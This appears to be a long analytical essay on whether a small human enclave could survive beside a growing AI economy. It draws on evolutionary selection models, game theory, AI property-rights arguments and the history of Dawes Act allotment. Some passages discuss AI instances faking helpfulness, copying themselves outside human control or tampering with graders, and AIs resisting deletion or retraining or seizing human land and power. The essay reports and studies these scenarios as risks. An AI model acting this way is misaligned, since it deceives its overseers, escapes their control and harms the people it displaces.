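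A lineage that never helps still has the largest average size over all possible histories, because it becomes enormous in the few histories without a failure. Over a long enough period, though, a failure is practically certain. Growth compounds, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor, and a single multiplication by zero sends that average to minus infinity. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, used the same kind of model to explain why people so often make seemingly random and poor decisions.

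The insurance works only if instances of the same lineage can behave differently. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, as Shulman's superorganisms might, a lineage cannot keep a fifth of its instances helping as a reserve. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either helping in every cycle or never helping. With the numbers above, it favours always helping only if the lineage's capacity to repair itself is below about 0.6% of what humans offer. If instances act independently, some helping survives until that capacity reaches about 20% of what humans offer.

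### How much help selection favours

If humans offer only restoration after failures, and aim it better than at random, selection favours the share

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}, \qquad r = 2s-1,$$

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1. Here $h_H$ is the capacity of humans to restore an instance and $h_A$ the lineage's capacity to restore itself. The value of the insurance is $p/c$, which rises when failures are common and helping is cheap. The term with $1-s$ is a deduction for self-directed instances that humans restore by mistake, since these get the benefit without paying for it. The term with $h_A/h_H$ is a deduction for self-repair.

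Suppose the lineage in the example has a tenth of the humans' restoration capacity. With perfect accuracy, the favoured share is $0.20 - 0 - 0.098$, or about 10%. The share drops below 4% if humans are right 95% of the time, and to zero if they are right 90% of the time. Once the lineage's own capacity reaches about a fifth of the humans', the share is zero even with perfect accuracy. Selection may therefore stop favouring help long before AI systems can do without people.

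Butler's argument fails when humans restore instances at random. Selection then favours giving humans no help, even if every lineage depends on them completely. If one lineage improves public health, more people are available to repair computers, but its rivals benefit just as much without doing any of the work. Hendrycks doubted that humans would have enough to offer AI systems in return for help. In this model humans do have something to offer, but it protects them only if they withhold it from lineages that don't help.

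### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can also insure itself by spending part of its earnings on learning to repair itself, which competes directly with helping. In the example, with $h_H$ set at 1, each unit of earnings spent on helping yields ten units of restoration from humans. If a unit spent on the lineage's own repair systems yields nine, selection favours helping and no investment in self-repair, but if it yields eleven, the lineage does best to stop helping altogether. Gradual technical progress could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

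The incentive can also disappear without new technology, through what Lo and Zhao call dilution. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances after each failure, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. In the example, doubling the AI population halves $h_H$ per instance, so $h_A/h_H$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the favoured share falls from about 10% to 0.4%. Slightly more growth reduces the share to zero. An enclave would be especially exposed to dilution because its repair crews would stay the same size while the machines outside multiplied.

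Whether the help ends for good depends on whether AI can keep growing without people. If a self-directed lineage yields $m$ instances for every one in a normal cycle and $h_A$ after a failure, it grows by itself in the long run when

$$p \log h_A + (1-p)\log m > 0.$$

In that case, dilution eventually ends all help permanently. If the left side is negative, the AI population cannot grow without limit. In one simulation of this kind, failures repeatedly cut the AI population back to a size at which human repair mattered again, and helping returned each time. Dilution also doesn't apply to every form of repair. A software patch can restore a million instances as easily as one, so a small enclave that wrote essential patches might keep its influence longer than one that supplied electricians.

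Humans may also stop checking which instances deserve restoration. Checking takes time and money, but people who never check also benefit from AI systems that help. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable trait. If its benefits reach everyone equally, people who don't check have more surviving children, and the checkers die out. Even if checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, selection favours help from AI only if enough people check. In the example, more than 85% of people have to check if checkers never err and everyone else restores at random.

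That part of the model is less convincing than dilution. People decide through governments and firms whether to inspect machines, and they can change those decisions within a few years. Governments can also tax everyone to pay for inspectors. But governments still often face free riding, and so would an enclave whenever its inhabitants relied on inspectors in other countries.

### The share that humans need

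Selection might favour some help without favouring enough of it. To find out how much is enough, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows, per human generation, at the rate

$$g + x\,\big[f b_+ - (1-f)\,b_-\big].$$

Here $g$ is human growth without AI, and $b_+$ and $b_-$ are the benefit of helpful AI activity and the harm of self-directed activity per unit of exposure. The exposure $x$ rises with the number of AI instances per human, up to a maximum $E$. They also assume that AI can outgrow humans without human help. Humans then survive in the long run if the share of helpful activity exceeds

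$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{b_- - g/E}{b_+ + b_-}$$

and die out if it stays below that.

Suppose benefit and harm are equal, with $b_+ = b_- = 1$, and humans grow by 1% per generation, so $g = 0.01$. If selection favours a helpful share of 10%, humans last only if the maximum exposure $E$ is below 0.0125. If AI lineages never helped, the limit would be 0.01, so the help widens the margin only slightly. When $E$ is 0.1, humans need 45% of AI activity to be helpful, and when $E$ is 1, they need 49.5%.

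A generation here means 25 to 30 years, so human growth of 1% per generation is very slow. A population that grew by 20% per generation could withstand about twenty times as much exposure. Fast growth therefore protects a population in this model, but an enclave, by definition, does not grow fast.

Lo and Zhao have no data for estimating these quantities. They are especially unsure of $p$, because nobody has a record of failures that wiped out every AI instance humans didn't restore. So they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that lineages could not repair themselves. In 2.4% of the combinations, selection favoured enough help for humans to survive. Making failures more frequent, human judgment more accurate, helping less burdensome or the required share smaller raised the figure to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and making all four changes raised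 it to 99.7%. These percentages mainly reflect the chosen ranges, so they are not estimates of humanity's chances.

### An enclave whose population stays constant

Lo and Zhao assume that $g$ is positive, so their results do not cover an enclave of constant size directly. But the formula suggests what would happen. As $g$ approaches zero, $g/E$ disappears and the required share approaches

$$\frac{b_-}{b_+ + b_-},$$

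which is one half when benefit and harm are equal. It no longer depends on exposure. A growing population can absorb a little harm each generation and still increase, but one that only replaces itself has no growth to offset the harm. If less than half of AI activity is helpful, it shrinks, however few AI systems there are.

The enclave might shrink very slowly. With a helpful share of 10% and an exposure of 0.01, it would lose about 0.8% of its people per generation and take more than two thousand years to halve. With an exposure of 1, it would halve within a single generation. Keeping AI at a distance could therefore greatly slow an enclave's losses, but could not stop them.

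Restoration after failures is unlikely to bring the helpful share to one half, because it can never support a share above $p/c$, which is 20% in the example. If failures occur in 2% of cycles, helping would have to cost less than 4% of an instance's earnings for the share to reach half, even if humans never made a mistake and AI lineages could not repair themselves.

A growing population might escape through a feedback that a static one lacks. In another version of the model, more humans means more capacity for repair, which makes helping more valuable to AI lineages and lets the human population grow further. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which the helpful share began below the required 32% and AI was still too scarce to do much harm. Humans won the race within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. AI suffered five failures in the first human generation of one run that humans won, and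 only one failure in that generation of a run they lost. Setbacks for AI gave humans time to multiply. An enclave of constant size would gain nothing from that time, because its repair capacity would not grow. If the helpful share started below one half, the enclave would begin to shrink at once, reducing its repair capacity and further weakening the incentive to help it.

Families in an enclave that limits its population by choice rather than necessity, however, could have more children if deaths rose. The value of $g$ that matters for survival would then be the growth they could achieve. This capacity to grow would help little if the harm were lost farmland, because more children would then mean less food for each.

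Lo and Zhao also find that if AI lineages cannot restore themselves at all, they cannot drive the human population to zero, even when they help too little for humans to grow. As people become fewer, repairs fail and each new failure destroys more of the AI population, which reduces the harm to humans. In a simulation with a helpful share of 20%, below the required 32%, the human population fell, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered, and then AI began to grow again. The result holds only if human repair capacity disappears along with the humans and exposure has an upper limit.

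The proof also relies on positive human growth, which lets people recover once AI has collapsed. An enclave that only replaced itself would stop losing people but would not regain those it had lost. If AI then grew back, the enclave could shrink further, until too few people remained to keep the machines running. The enclave would also get this protection only if its own people did the repairs, because AI lineages that relied on engineers elsewhere could keep running without it.

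### Rewards and penalties

Humans can do more than repair machines after a failure. They can also pay helpful instances in normal times, with data, hardware or money. Let $B$ be this reward as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings. If

$$rB \geq c,$$

selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, and Lo and Zhao point out that the accuracy of human judgment plays the part of relatedness. Hendrycks argued that kinship could not protect humans because we are not related to AI systems, but accurate payment could do the same job.

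In the example, a reward of 10% of earnings would therefore make every instance help. A reward of about 7% would make half of them help, which is the share a static enclave needs. But the total cost rises with the number of instances. After ten doublings of the AI population, the enclave would have to pay about a thousand times as much for the same effect. It could afford this only if its income grew with the machine economy, for instance through shares in AI firms. Otherwise dilution would weaken its rewards, as it does its repairs.

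For now, humans can also refuse to run AI systems that serve only themselves. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces the reproduction of any instance humans judge to be self-directed. An instance can also spend 15% of its earnings to look helpful, or 20% to copy itself outside human control. If helping costs 10% and the judges are wrong in a tenth of cases, real helpfulness wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a smaller penalty, instances do better by accepting it than by helping. With a larger one, helpful instances lose so much to mistaken judgments that they would do better by pretending. The paper cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

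Good behaviour under such controls may not last when they end. Suppose helping puts a lineage at a 5% disadvantage in each AI cycle, humans go back to restoring instances at random, and fifty AI cycles fit into one human generation. Within that generation, a lineage whose instances always help shrinks to about 8% of its original size relative to a self-directed rival. With accurate restoration, the change can be much slower. In three simulated cases, an average of at least 87% of AI activity was still helpful during the first human generation after control ended, although in one of them selection would eventually reduce it to 20%. The typical time to get close to the final level ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, so people could mistake the delay for lasting goodwill.

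The delay might be shorter for AI systems that improve themselves. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares ordinary selection with learning that passes to later generations, and with agents that produce several variants of themselves and keep the best. When learning works well enough, these agents adapt fastest. Another companion, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), concludes that the behaviour that persists under selection depends on what the environment rewards. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes mutual benefit under governance as a framework for coexistence. If Lo and Zhao are right, that governance would have to keep rewarding help for as long as AI lineages compete.

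Control also requires people who can manage without AI, since nobody can credibly threaten to switch off a system they need. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao suppose that keeping this independence reduces people's reproduction by 30% in normal times, but that only independent people have children in a generation when AI systems fail. Selection then favours independence in proportion to the risk. With a 0.2% chance of failure per AI cycle and fifty cycles per human generation, it favours independence about a third of the time. An enclave with its own farms and power stations could insure the rest of humanity against such failures. That insurance would be worth less if AI were more reliable.

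### Where land and property would come in

Lo and Zhao's model does not include land, prices or property, although they acknowledge that their treatment of human growth is deliberately simple. They assume that self-directed AI activity harms humans and represent all of that harm with $b_-$. For an enclave, $b_-$ would have to cover higher food prices, pollution, seizure and other harms that have different causes and remedies. The model also has no limit on resources. When helpful activity exceeds the required share, both populations grow forever, which could not happen on a planet with a fixed supply of land and energy.

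Lo and Zhao's results depend heavily on their assumption of harm. A lineage that spends all its earnings on copying itself might hurt nobody if, for instance, it bought electricity from new solar farms in a desert. Korinek and Stiglitz's model suggests that harm would come eventually, as machines bid for land and energy, but how much would depend on who owned the land.

An enclave in the example with no growth of its own would need half of AI activity to be helpful if the benefit $b_+$ and the harm $b_-$ were equal. If secure ownership and limits on pollution cut $b_-$ to a ninth of $b_+$, the required share would fall to 10%, and the help that selection already favours would be just enough. Once dilution had ended that help, the enclave could keep its population only if $b_-$ were zero, meaning that its AI neighbours did it no harm.

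## Property rights as protection: the case for them and the objections

Secure property rights would reduce the harm in Lo and Zhao's model only if AI lineages respected them. AIs may one day be much better than humans at both enforcing and breaking property rules, so they would need a reason to keep rules that protect humans. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson argued that machines will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that if humans live under the same law, it can protect them even from machines whose values they don't share. The comfortable retirement he later imagined for humans beside the em economy depends on the same idea.

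### The jungle

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows what could happen with no law at all. He adapts the jungle economy, a model in which everyone can take whatever weaker agents own. Taking uses up no resources, and nobody can form an alliance. If one AI is stronger than each individual human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything. If humans could join forces, the AI would have to be stronger than all of them combined.

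In a fuller version of the model, the AI starts with no strength and has to pay for it. Let $f(s)$ be the resources owned by humans of strength $s$, which runs from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and let $c(s)$ be the cost of reaching that strength. The AI gains by becoming slightly stronger as long as

$$f(s) > c'(s),$$

which means that its next victims own more than the extra strength costs. Suppose that total resources are 1 and that humans of every strength own equal amounts, so $f(s) = 1$. If reaching strength $s$ costs $s^2$, the AI stops at 0.5. By then it has taken half of everything and spent a quarter on becoming strong. If the cost is only $0.4s^2$, it takes everything.

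In both cases the weakest lose first, and the AI uses what it takes from them to become strong enough to rob the next. An enclave that stays the same size while its neighbours grow will sink towards the bottom of the ranking by strength. Stronger owners would have good reason to defend it, since otherwise they would face a richer robber later, but the model rules out alliances, and property law is partly an alliance of this kind.

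Gans also argues that an AI might restrain itself without any law. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would then have to build another AI whose goal is to gain power, and the second AI would take everything from the first. A clever paperclip AI would therefore never switch it on. This argument applies only to AIs that don't already seek power and can't become stronger by themselves. It also would not stop a human government from building the power-seeking AI.

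### Trade instead of a first strike

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, say they think today's law pushes humans and AIs towards something like the jungle. They point out that an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company can delete or retrain the system at any time, and has good reason to if the system's goals differ from the company's. A capable system would foresee this and try to prevent it. Threatening to punish the system would achieve little, since it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

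They represent the situation as a game in which each side either attacks, aiming to disempower the other permanently, or holds back:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on their order.

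A treaty not to attack would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve it either. In one version of the game, humans exploit AIs but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 and the humans 3,500, and both sides prefer this to fighting. But if a lone attacker could win only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such division would work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans more than 3,000 to keep to the arrangement, which together exceed the 3,999 available.

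Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for an hour of computing time, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes are small. In their model, each exchange gives each side a gain of 3, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by striking first.

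They leave out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That holds only when discounting is very light. If each exchange is worth a fraction $\rho$ less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth

$$\frac{3}{\rho},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $\rho$ is below 0.06%. For a trader who values everything 5% less for each year of delay, a hundred exchanges a year are worth about 5,850 in all, but fifty a year are worth only about 2,900. Peace therefore depends on frequent or valuable trade between patient partners.

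The peace also depends on neither side knowing when trade will stop. If both knew which exchange would be the last, neither would have anything to lose by attacking after it. Each would want to strike first, and expecting an attack could lead them to fight long before the final exchange. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that the number of rounds is indefinite. Even then, mutual attack is possible, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein see granting rights partly as a signal that lets each side expect restraint from the other.

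Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims also have less religious conflict today. In both cases, however, both sides had something to sell.

### When humans have little to sell

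An enclave could sell its resources, but Salib and Goldstein note that this supports peace only until the resources have changed hands. Leasing land would extend the relationship, but the tenant could then avoid all future rent by seizing the land.

They argue that whether human work keeps its value depends on which resource AIs lack. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, even though it could do the job better itself, because people don't run on chips and hiring them frees chips to look for primes. If it is short of energy, hiring people makes no sense, because they need energy too and use it less efficiently. The AI would do better to take over the world's power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". An enclave of farmers beside a solar-powered economy looks uncomfortably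 like the second case.

The destruction caused by war might still protect people who have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peace that gave them slightly more. An enclave would have a much worse chance of winning, but the AIs would also have much less to gain by defeating it. If it held 0.1% of all resources and the AIs were certain to win, they would still lose more than they gained unless the war destroyed less than 0.1% of the total. Retreating humans could also ruin what they were about to lose, as armies have burned their own crops. But a sufficiently powerful AI might win so quickly and with so few resources that neither kind of damage would deter it.

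### The fear of being next

In the 2026 AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi defends a version of Hanson's argument that works even if humans have nothing to sell. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own the same things people own. Humans could live entirely off their land and shares. In his view, AIs would leave them alone because robbing them would frighten every other owner.

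He illustrates this with Alaska. By his rough estimate, all the property in the state is worth a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and share out the property. Alaskans couldn't win the resulting war, but owners in every other state would wonder who was next. People don't bother to clean the floors of a restaurant they expect to lose. Everyone would work and invest less, and there would be less to buy.

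Assadi describes three groups of AIs, called A, B and C from least to most able. If the Bs and Cs joined in robbing humans, the As would see that they were the weakest owners left. They might still be useful, but newer models would eventually make them obsolete, leaving them in the same position as the humans. A rule that those who don't work may not keep their property is bad for anyone who expects to stop working.

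A small calculation suggests how strong this deterrent could be. An asset that pays 5 a year for ever is worth 100 to an owner who discounts the future at 5%. If the owner begins to fear a 1% chance each year of losing it, its value falls to

$$\frac{5}{0.05 + 0.01} \approx 83.$$

Seizing an enclave that holds 0.1% of the world's wealth would leave the other owners worse off as a group if it raised their annual chance of losing their own property by even 1 in 20,000. By this reasoning, a small enclave is safer than a large one, because its neighbours would gain little by seizing it and would put far more of their own wealth at risk.

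However, an AI lineage that takes the enclave alone keeps the whole prize and bears only part of the damage. A lineage with a tenth of the world's wealth would lose by taking the enclave only if doing so raised its own yearly risk by at least one in 2,000. For a lineage no richer than the enclave, the rise would have to be at least one in 20. Fear, like a fine, therefore deters large owners better than small ones, and the large owners would have to police the small ones. Assadi told AXRP that AIs might do this to protect the system.

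His main historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. But the country was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't be the only cause. The confiscation was also much broader than the seizure of one small enclave would be. The example shows how much an economy can lose when most owners feel unsafe, but it doesn't show how easily robbing a few owners would make the rest feel unsafe.

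Training an AI is expensive, and under the proposal few companies would pay for it, because the AI could then keep its wages. On AXRP, Assadi answers that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings voluntarily, or the law could give the developer a share. Companies would then have a direct financial reason to build AIs that share their aims. If nobody knew how to do that, fewer people would build powerful AIs, and he does not mind that outcome.

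### Drawing the line at humans

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubts that other owners would see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves. AIs could agree to exclude from property protections only those who produce nothing, or only biological beings. The second boundary would be easy to recognize, and it could never exclude an AI.

History supports this objection. In the American South, the law denied enslaved people any property for generations while carefully protecting their owners' land, and few white landowners seem to have concluded that they might be next. The way people treat animals is further evidence. Eating pork helps set a dangerous precedent if AIs come to see humans as we see pigs, yet Filan notes that most people who work on AI risk, and so have thought about such things, are not vegetarians.

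Assadi replies that we don't trade with animals because they can't understand an offer. If ants could, people would pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans do understand property and contracts, and would have shared a legal system with AIs from the start. Filan suggests that AIs might invent ways of cooperating that humans can't use, such as accurately simulating one another to see who would cheat. Assadi answers that someone who sells ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. He adds that some AIs would probably lack such an ability too, and would worry about a rule that excluded everyone without it.

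This last reply works against a line based on ability, because abilities are matters of degree and today's best model will be overtaken. It is much weaker against a line based on being human. There, Assadi would need AIs to suspect that a group willing to rob one class of owners for convenience will later rob another. Some might well suspect this, but the American South shows that such suspicions can stay weak for a long time.

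Business ties may protect an excluded group better than sympathy or analogy. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated everything its victims owned and often pursued wealthy merchants whose families had converted from Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants couldn't get it back, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, so the confiscations also hurt merchants who hadn't been targeted. The Inquisition continued anyway, because it had its own reasons and the king could do little to stop it. Still, if thousands of an enclave's AI neighbours held its bonds, leases and insurance contracts, they would all stand to lose money if someone seized it.

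### Neighbours who need nobody

The argument also depends on no owner being strong enough to ignore the others' fears. Filan describes a case in which strong AIs that can never become obsolete do 60% of all work and weaker AIs do the other 40%. Assadi expects that if the strong AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones would strike or demand higher wages, which might cost the strong AIs more than the humans' property was worth. Filan objects that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option Alaska's conquerors didn't have.

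Assadi told AXRP that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers, leaving nothing to capture. He argues that breaking a computer is much easier than making land permanently useless. He may be right, but a human enclave would be exposed because it could not make the same threat. Its fields and sunlight would survive almost anything its inhabitants could do to them.

He also thinks a good economy will always need small, cheap models for simple tasks, so any that were killed would have to be replaced. That gives strong AIs a reason to keep weak workers, but those workers needn't own anything. Assadi accepts that property rights would do little against one AI, or one well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrew the whole world economy. Mainly for this reason, he puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% even if AIs get property rights, and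 he guesses it would be about twice as high without them.

Such an owner would be in the position of Gans's strongest AI. Shulman's superorganisms might reach that position as a group. Their near-identical members would have no reason to fear one another, so they would not need a law to keep the peace among themselves.

### Losing part of the land

Most conquerors have not taken everything. On AXRP, Assadi mentions that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands and titles throughout British rule. He also relates an account in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax it instead. He regards the near-extermination of the Tasmanians as the closest historical parallel to an AI catastrophe. But the settlers were vastly more powerful than the Tasmanians,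 and the two groups had never shared a system of property.

These examples are less reassuring for an enclave than for humanity. A conqueror who spares the local nobles to rule their subjects still needs the subjects. Assadi also concedes that taking part of a weaker group's land can be economically rational. He gives the example of Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native American tribes to take up modern farming and give up most of their territory in partly forced sales. A neighbour run by AIs could defend a similar plan by claiming that people could live just as well on a tenth of the land if they adopted better technology, and that everyone would gain from the rest.

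Small violations may also encourage others. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, and that after the first success the others would have less reason to hold back. If a hundred such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. Assadi finds this worrying and again answers that AIs would have to police each other. As an example of such policing failing, he cites the US government's refusal to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

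### A tax on what land is worth

An enclave can lose its land to taxes without anyone breaking a property rule. Suppose AIs can vote, or a government serves their interests, and the government taxes all land at 1% of its market value. No owner has reason to fear being next, because everyone already pays the same rate. But a field's market value is what the highest bidder would pay, so once AIs want the sunlight, the farmer is taxed on what the field would be worth as a site for a solar plant.

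Take an owner with land worth \$300,000 and an income of \$60,000. The tax is \$3,000 at first and doubles every year with the value of the land. It passes \$60,000 in the fifth year. What remains for the owner depends on how fast the income grows:

| Years from now | Tax | Left if income stays at \$60,000 | Left if income grows 50% a year | Left if income doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
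| 0 | \$3,000 | \$57,000 | \$57,000 | \$57,000 |
| 4 | \$48,000 | \$12,000 | about \$256,000 | \$912,000 |
| 5 | \$96,000 | –\$36,000 | about \$360,000 | \$1.8 million |
| 10 | \$3.1 million | –\$3 million | about \$388,000 | \$58 million |
| 11 | \$6.1 million | –\$6.1 million | –\$954,000 | \$117 million |

If the income doubles too, the tax stays at 5% of it. If the income instead grows by 50% a year, the owner becomes much richer for a decade and then can't pay the tax. Fast income growth therefore only delays the problem unless it keeps pace with land values.

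Owners could get such an income by holding shares in the firms that want the land, or by leasing out part of it. If annual rent is 5% of the land's value, leasing out a fifth of the farm always covers a 1% tax. The family keeps its title but loses the use of that fifth. But rents may be much lower relative to value, because buyers who expect land prices to rise will pay a high price now. If rent is 0.8% of value, even leasing out the whole farm would not cover the tax.

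A more direct reply is to exempt the enclave or limit how fast its tax can rise. Since 1978, California has normally limited increases in a property's taxable value to 2% a year while the property keeps the same owner. Under that rule, the owner in the example would pay about \$3,660 after ten years instead of \$3.1 million. But the government would then be giving up more than \$3 million a year for this one owner. That sum would double every year, so the case for repealing the limit would look increasingly strong to everyone else. A tax on the value of raw materials could work the same way, with the owner of a mountain taxed on the metal inside it.

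Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite case, in which AIs have property but no vote and humans could tax it all away. They note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship are in this position today, and that few governments tax them into ruin, since this would destroy the gains from dealing with them. AI voters would have the same reason for restraint only as long as they gained from dealing with humans. Foreign companies are also protected because they can leave. An enclave of people who live quietly on their own farms offers AIs no such gains, and its people can't take their land elsewhere.

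Who gets to vote therefore matters a great deal. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about political rights for AIs, but they would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight. If AIs could vote and copy themselves freely, one AI could become a million voters after twenty doublings. Denying AIs the vote would prevent this for a while, though AIs could still fund the campaigns of people who wanted the same tax.

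### Who keeps the institutions running

A land title is worth only as much as the registry, courts and police behind it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such institutions to serve people less as AIs take over the work of running them, and the losses to reinforce each other. For example, those who gain wealth can use it to influence the law and public opinion, and so gain more. Judges who rely on AI to interpret laws, and legislators who rely on it to draft them, could reshape human property rights over decades through thousands of reasonable decisions, without anyone abolishing those rights.

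Assadi and Hanson could reply that a shared law is most useful in this situation. Assadi expects AIs' values to drift even if the first AIs are loyal to their makers, and he wants property rights to protect humans as that loyalty fades. He told AXRP that AIs will probably end up with most of the world's property whatever we do, because they will earn more and invest it. He accepts a smaller share for humans but hopes they won't end up with less in absolute terms. If AI owners maintain the courts for their own sake, humans may not need to influence the courts.

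This reply is convincing for rules that AIs will want themselves, such as those that secure titles, enforce contracts and give some protection to owners who have stopped working. But people also rely on rules that AIs have little use for, such as limits on poisons in rivers, rights to drinking water, and a child's right to inherit a farm. AIs could let these rules lapse without making any AI's property less secure, so the fear of losing their own property next would not give them a reason to keep the rules.

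Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. A court could refuse to recognize an AI's contracts or property if the AI used its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans, and a legislature could add a duty not to pollute. Such conditions work while humans, or AIs that answer to them, control the courts. They become less reliable as that control weakens, because AI owners who gain a majority would have strong reason to keep the rights and drop the conditions. The enclave could run its own registry, courts and police, but they would have no power over a neighbour who diverted a river upstream.

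## A historical test: the allotment of Native American reservations

History offers some evidence on whether shared law protects weak owners. In 1887, Native American tribes held about 138 million acres of the United States, slightly more than the area of France. Treaties, statutes and presidential orders recognized their reservations, and a much faster-growing society surrounded them. By 1934, they had lost 65% of their land, leaving about 48 million acres, while the population of the United States had doubled about once, from roughly 59 million to 126 million. Nearly all of the loss happened through laws, contracts and taxes.

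### Dividing the reservations

Most tribes held their land in common, and no member could sell a piece of it. The General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, allowed the federal government to divide reservations into individual plots, or allotments. According to the Native Governance Center's *Legacies of Allotment and Indigenous Resistance*, most plots were between 40 and 160 acres. The government held legal title to each plot in trust for 25 years. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* explains that the holder could use the land during that time but needed federal approval to sell or lease it. After 25 years, the holder would receive full title.

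Any land left after everyone had a plot counted as "surplus", and the government could pass it to settlers. The size of the plots made a large surplus almost unavoidable. Tribal land totaled 138 million acres, and the 1890 census counted about 250,000 Native people, so there were about 550 acres per person. Even if every one of them had received 160 acres, the plots would have covered only 40 million acres.

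Thomas Jefferson's plan to have the tribes take up modern farming rested on similar reasoning. By that logic, every improvement in farming increases the surplus of land. Officials also chose which land was surplus, and the Indian Land Tenure Foundation notes that on many reservations they chose the most productive land. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* adds that the tribes were paid for some of this land, while the government simply opened other parts to homesteaders.

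FEMA and the Indian Land Tenure Foundation both say Native land fell from 138 million to 48 million acres, a loss of 90 million, but other accounts differ. A book extract in Perlego's *Dawes Act* puts the loss at 86 million acres. Treaties Matter, an educational website, starts from 150 million acres and counts 90 million as surplus. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* gives a surplus of only about 60 million. This lower figure fits better with FEMA's statement that surplus land made up most of the loss, since individual owners also lost a great deal. On these figures, about two thirds of the lost land never belonged to an individual Native owner, and roughly 30 million acres were lost in other ways, mostly after allotment.

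### From trust land to taxable land

Many holders received full title before the 25 years were up. Project 1492's *Allotment Assimilation* explains that the Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior judge a holder "competent" and grant full ownership early. The new owner could then sell the land, and the county could tax it. Officials issued some of these titles without the holder's consent, so a family could lose its protection by being judged competent.

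An owner who didn't pay the tax could lose the farm at a public auction. If a 160-acre plot was worth \$10 an acre and the tax was 1%, the owner would owe \$16 a year, and many owners had little cash. *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that most allotted land was unsuitable for agriculture and that the government often provided no more than \$10 per person a year for farming equipment. The government also forced some holders to lease out land it thought they were using badly, usually for little money.

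The amount of land lost to tax auctions is hard to establish. The federal land table for 1934 in Wilson's *Indian Land Tenure, Economic Status, and Population Trends* combines land lost through sales, grants of full title and certificates of competency in a single column. After losing the protection of trust status, an owner might sell at a good price or lose the farm to a county auction, and the table would make these cases hard to tell apart.

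The problem with plots that stayed in trust was divided ownership. When a holder died, the heirs usually inherited shares in the whole plot instead of separate pieces. If every owner left four heirs, a 160-acre plot would have 64 owners after three generations and 1,024 after five, when each share would equal about a sixth of an acre. Fiveable's *Homestead Act*, a study guide, describes plots with hundreds or thousands of owners, many of them idle because the owners couldn't agree on how to use them. Congress tried to consolidate the shares in 1983 but ran into difficulties.

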